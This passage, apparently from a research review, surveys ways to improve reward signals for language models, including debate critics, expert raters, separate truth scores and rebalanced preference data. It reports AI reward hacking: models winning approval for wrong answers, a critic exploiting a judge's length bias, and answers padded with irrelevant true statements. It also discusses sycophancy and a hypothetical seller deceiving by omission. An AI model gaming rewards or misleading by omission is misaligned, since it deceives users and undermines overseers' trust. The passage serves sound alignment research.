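None of these experiments tested what a model would learn from the judgements. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers.

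The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, which also left less room for careful explanation. Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of several oversight methods, in which debate did best but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

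### Expert raters

An expert, such as a laptop engineer, would think of the battery without an opponent bringing it up, but experts don't always agree with each other. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers, and found that the two experts disagreed on about half of the pairs.

In 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. The choice of raters can therefore change the individual labels that a reward model learns from, though Jha didn't train a reward model to measure the effect. The pairs weren't about deception, and the analysis doesn't show that the experts were right when the groups disagreed.

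Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who uses AI judges to save money on experts may therefore get judgements closer to the crowdworkers' preferences.

Cost is the usual obstacle. Seven participants in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of people who manage annotation, said that time and money kept them from using experts regularly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used careful but less specialised annotation, done by fewer than 20 trained annotators over about nine months. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, excluding unpaid work by the researchers. The effort seems to have been worthwhile, since adding 12 million pairs without such care hardly improved the reward model.

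Debate would cost far more per judgement. The COVID-19 tasks took about 11 minutes each, which would cost roughly $5 to $17 at the $28 to $90 an hour that Meta's Community Alignment annotators earned. Developers could reserve debates and experts for sales and advice, which often can't be checked automatically, and use cheaper methods for code and mathematics.

### Separate scores for truth and appeal

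Annotators can also judge whether an answer is true separately from how much they like it. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, experts first said whether each of two answers was correct and then compared them. After the researchers revised the instructions to tell experts to look for omissions as well as errors, and to concentrate on major ones, the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

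Raters who agree more may not be more accurate, since they can all believe the same false claim. But asking about major omissions would at least prompt a rater to consider what the silent laptop reply leaves out. Asking about truth may not be enough by itself, because users who had to judge whether a sentence was true still preferred a false answer to an admission of ignorance.

Separate scores also let a developer decide how much honesty should count. In the earlier example, the silent reply's warmth (+0.5) outweighed its silence about the battery (−0.3). Doubling the weight on candour would put the silent reply 0.1 behind (0.5 − 0.6). The reward system in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) similarly combines a score for human preference with a separate factual check, which uses either a search engine or a language model's own knowledge.

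A model can also game a reward based on a truth score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several training methods meant to reduce false claims. Some methods produced long answers, and about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant statements. One method's reward rose with the number of these statements, so a model could raise its score by padding its answers. Another method's reward favoured short answers.

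A deceptive seller could do well under either reward. Without mentioning the battery, it could list the laptop's weight, ports and screen resolution to collect points for accuracy, or it could keep its answer short. A score based on true statements would reward candour only if it also accounted for what the answer should have included.

### Different annotators and rebalanced data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who audited three preference datasets for sycophancy, suggest recruiting a more representative group of annotators and collecting a wider range of examples. Developers would then check how often raters rewarded agreement with valid and invalid claims, and adjust the weight of each kind of example before training. The researchers didn't train any models on the preference data, so they haven't shown that any of these changes would work.

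The results from Community Alignment's international annotators give the first proposal some support, though the dataset's answers also came from a different process. A representative group also isn't necessarily knowledgeable. People from five countries may disagree about values without any of them knowing the laptop's battery life.

Rebalancing needs care because the examples in which the user should be corrected may have the worst judgements, as with Chatbot Arena's votes on invalid moral claims. Giving those examples more weight would train a model to agree even more, while reducing their weight would limit the effect of some bad judgements but leave few examples in which raters preferred a correction. A developer would need new judgements on those pairs from raters who had a reason to question the user's side of the story.
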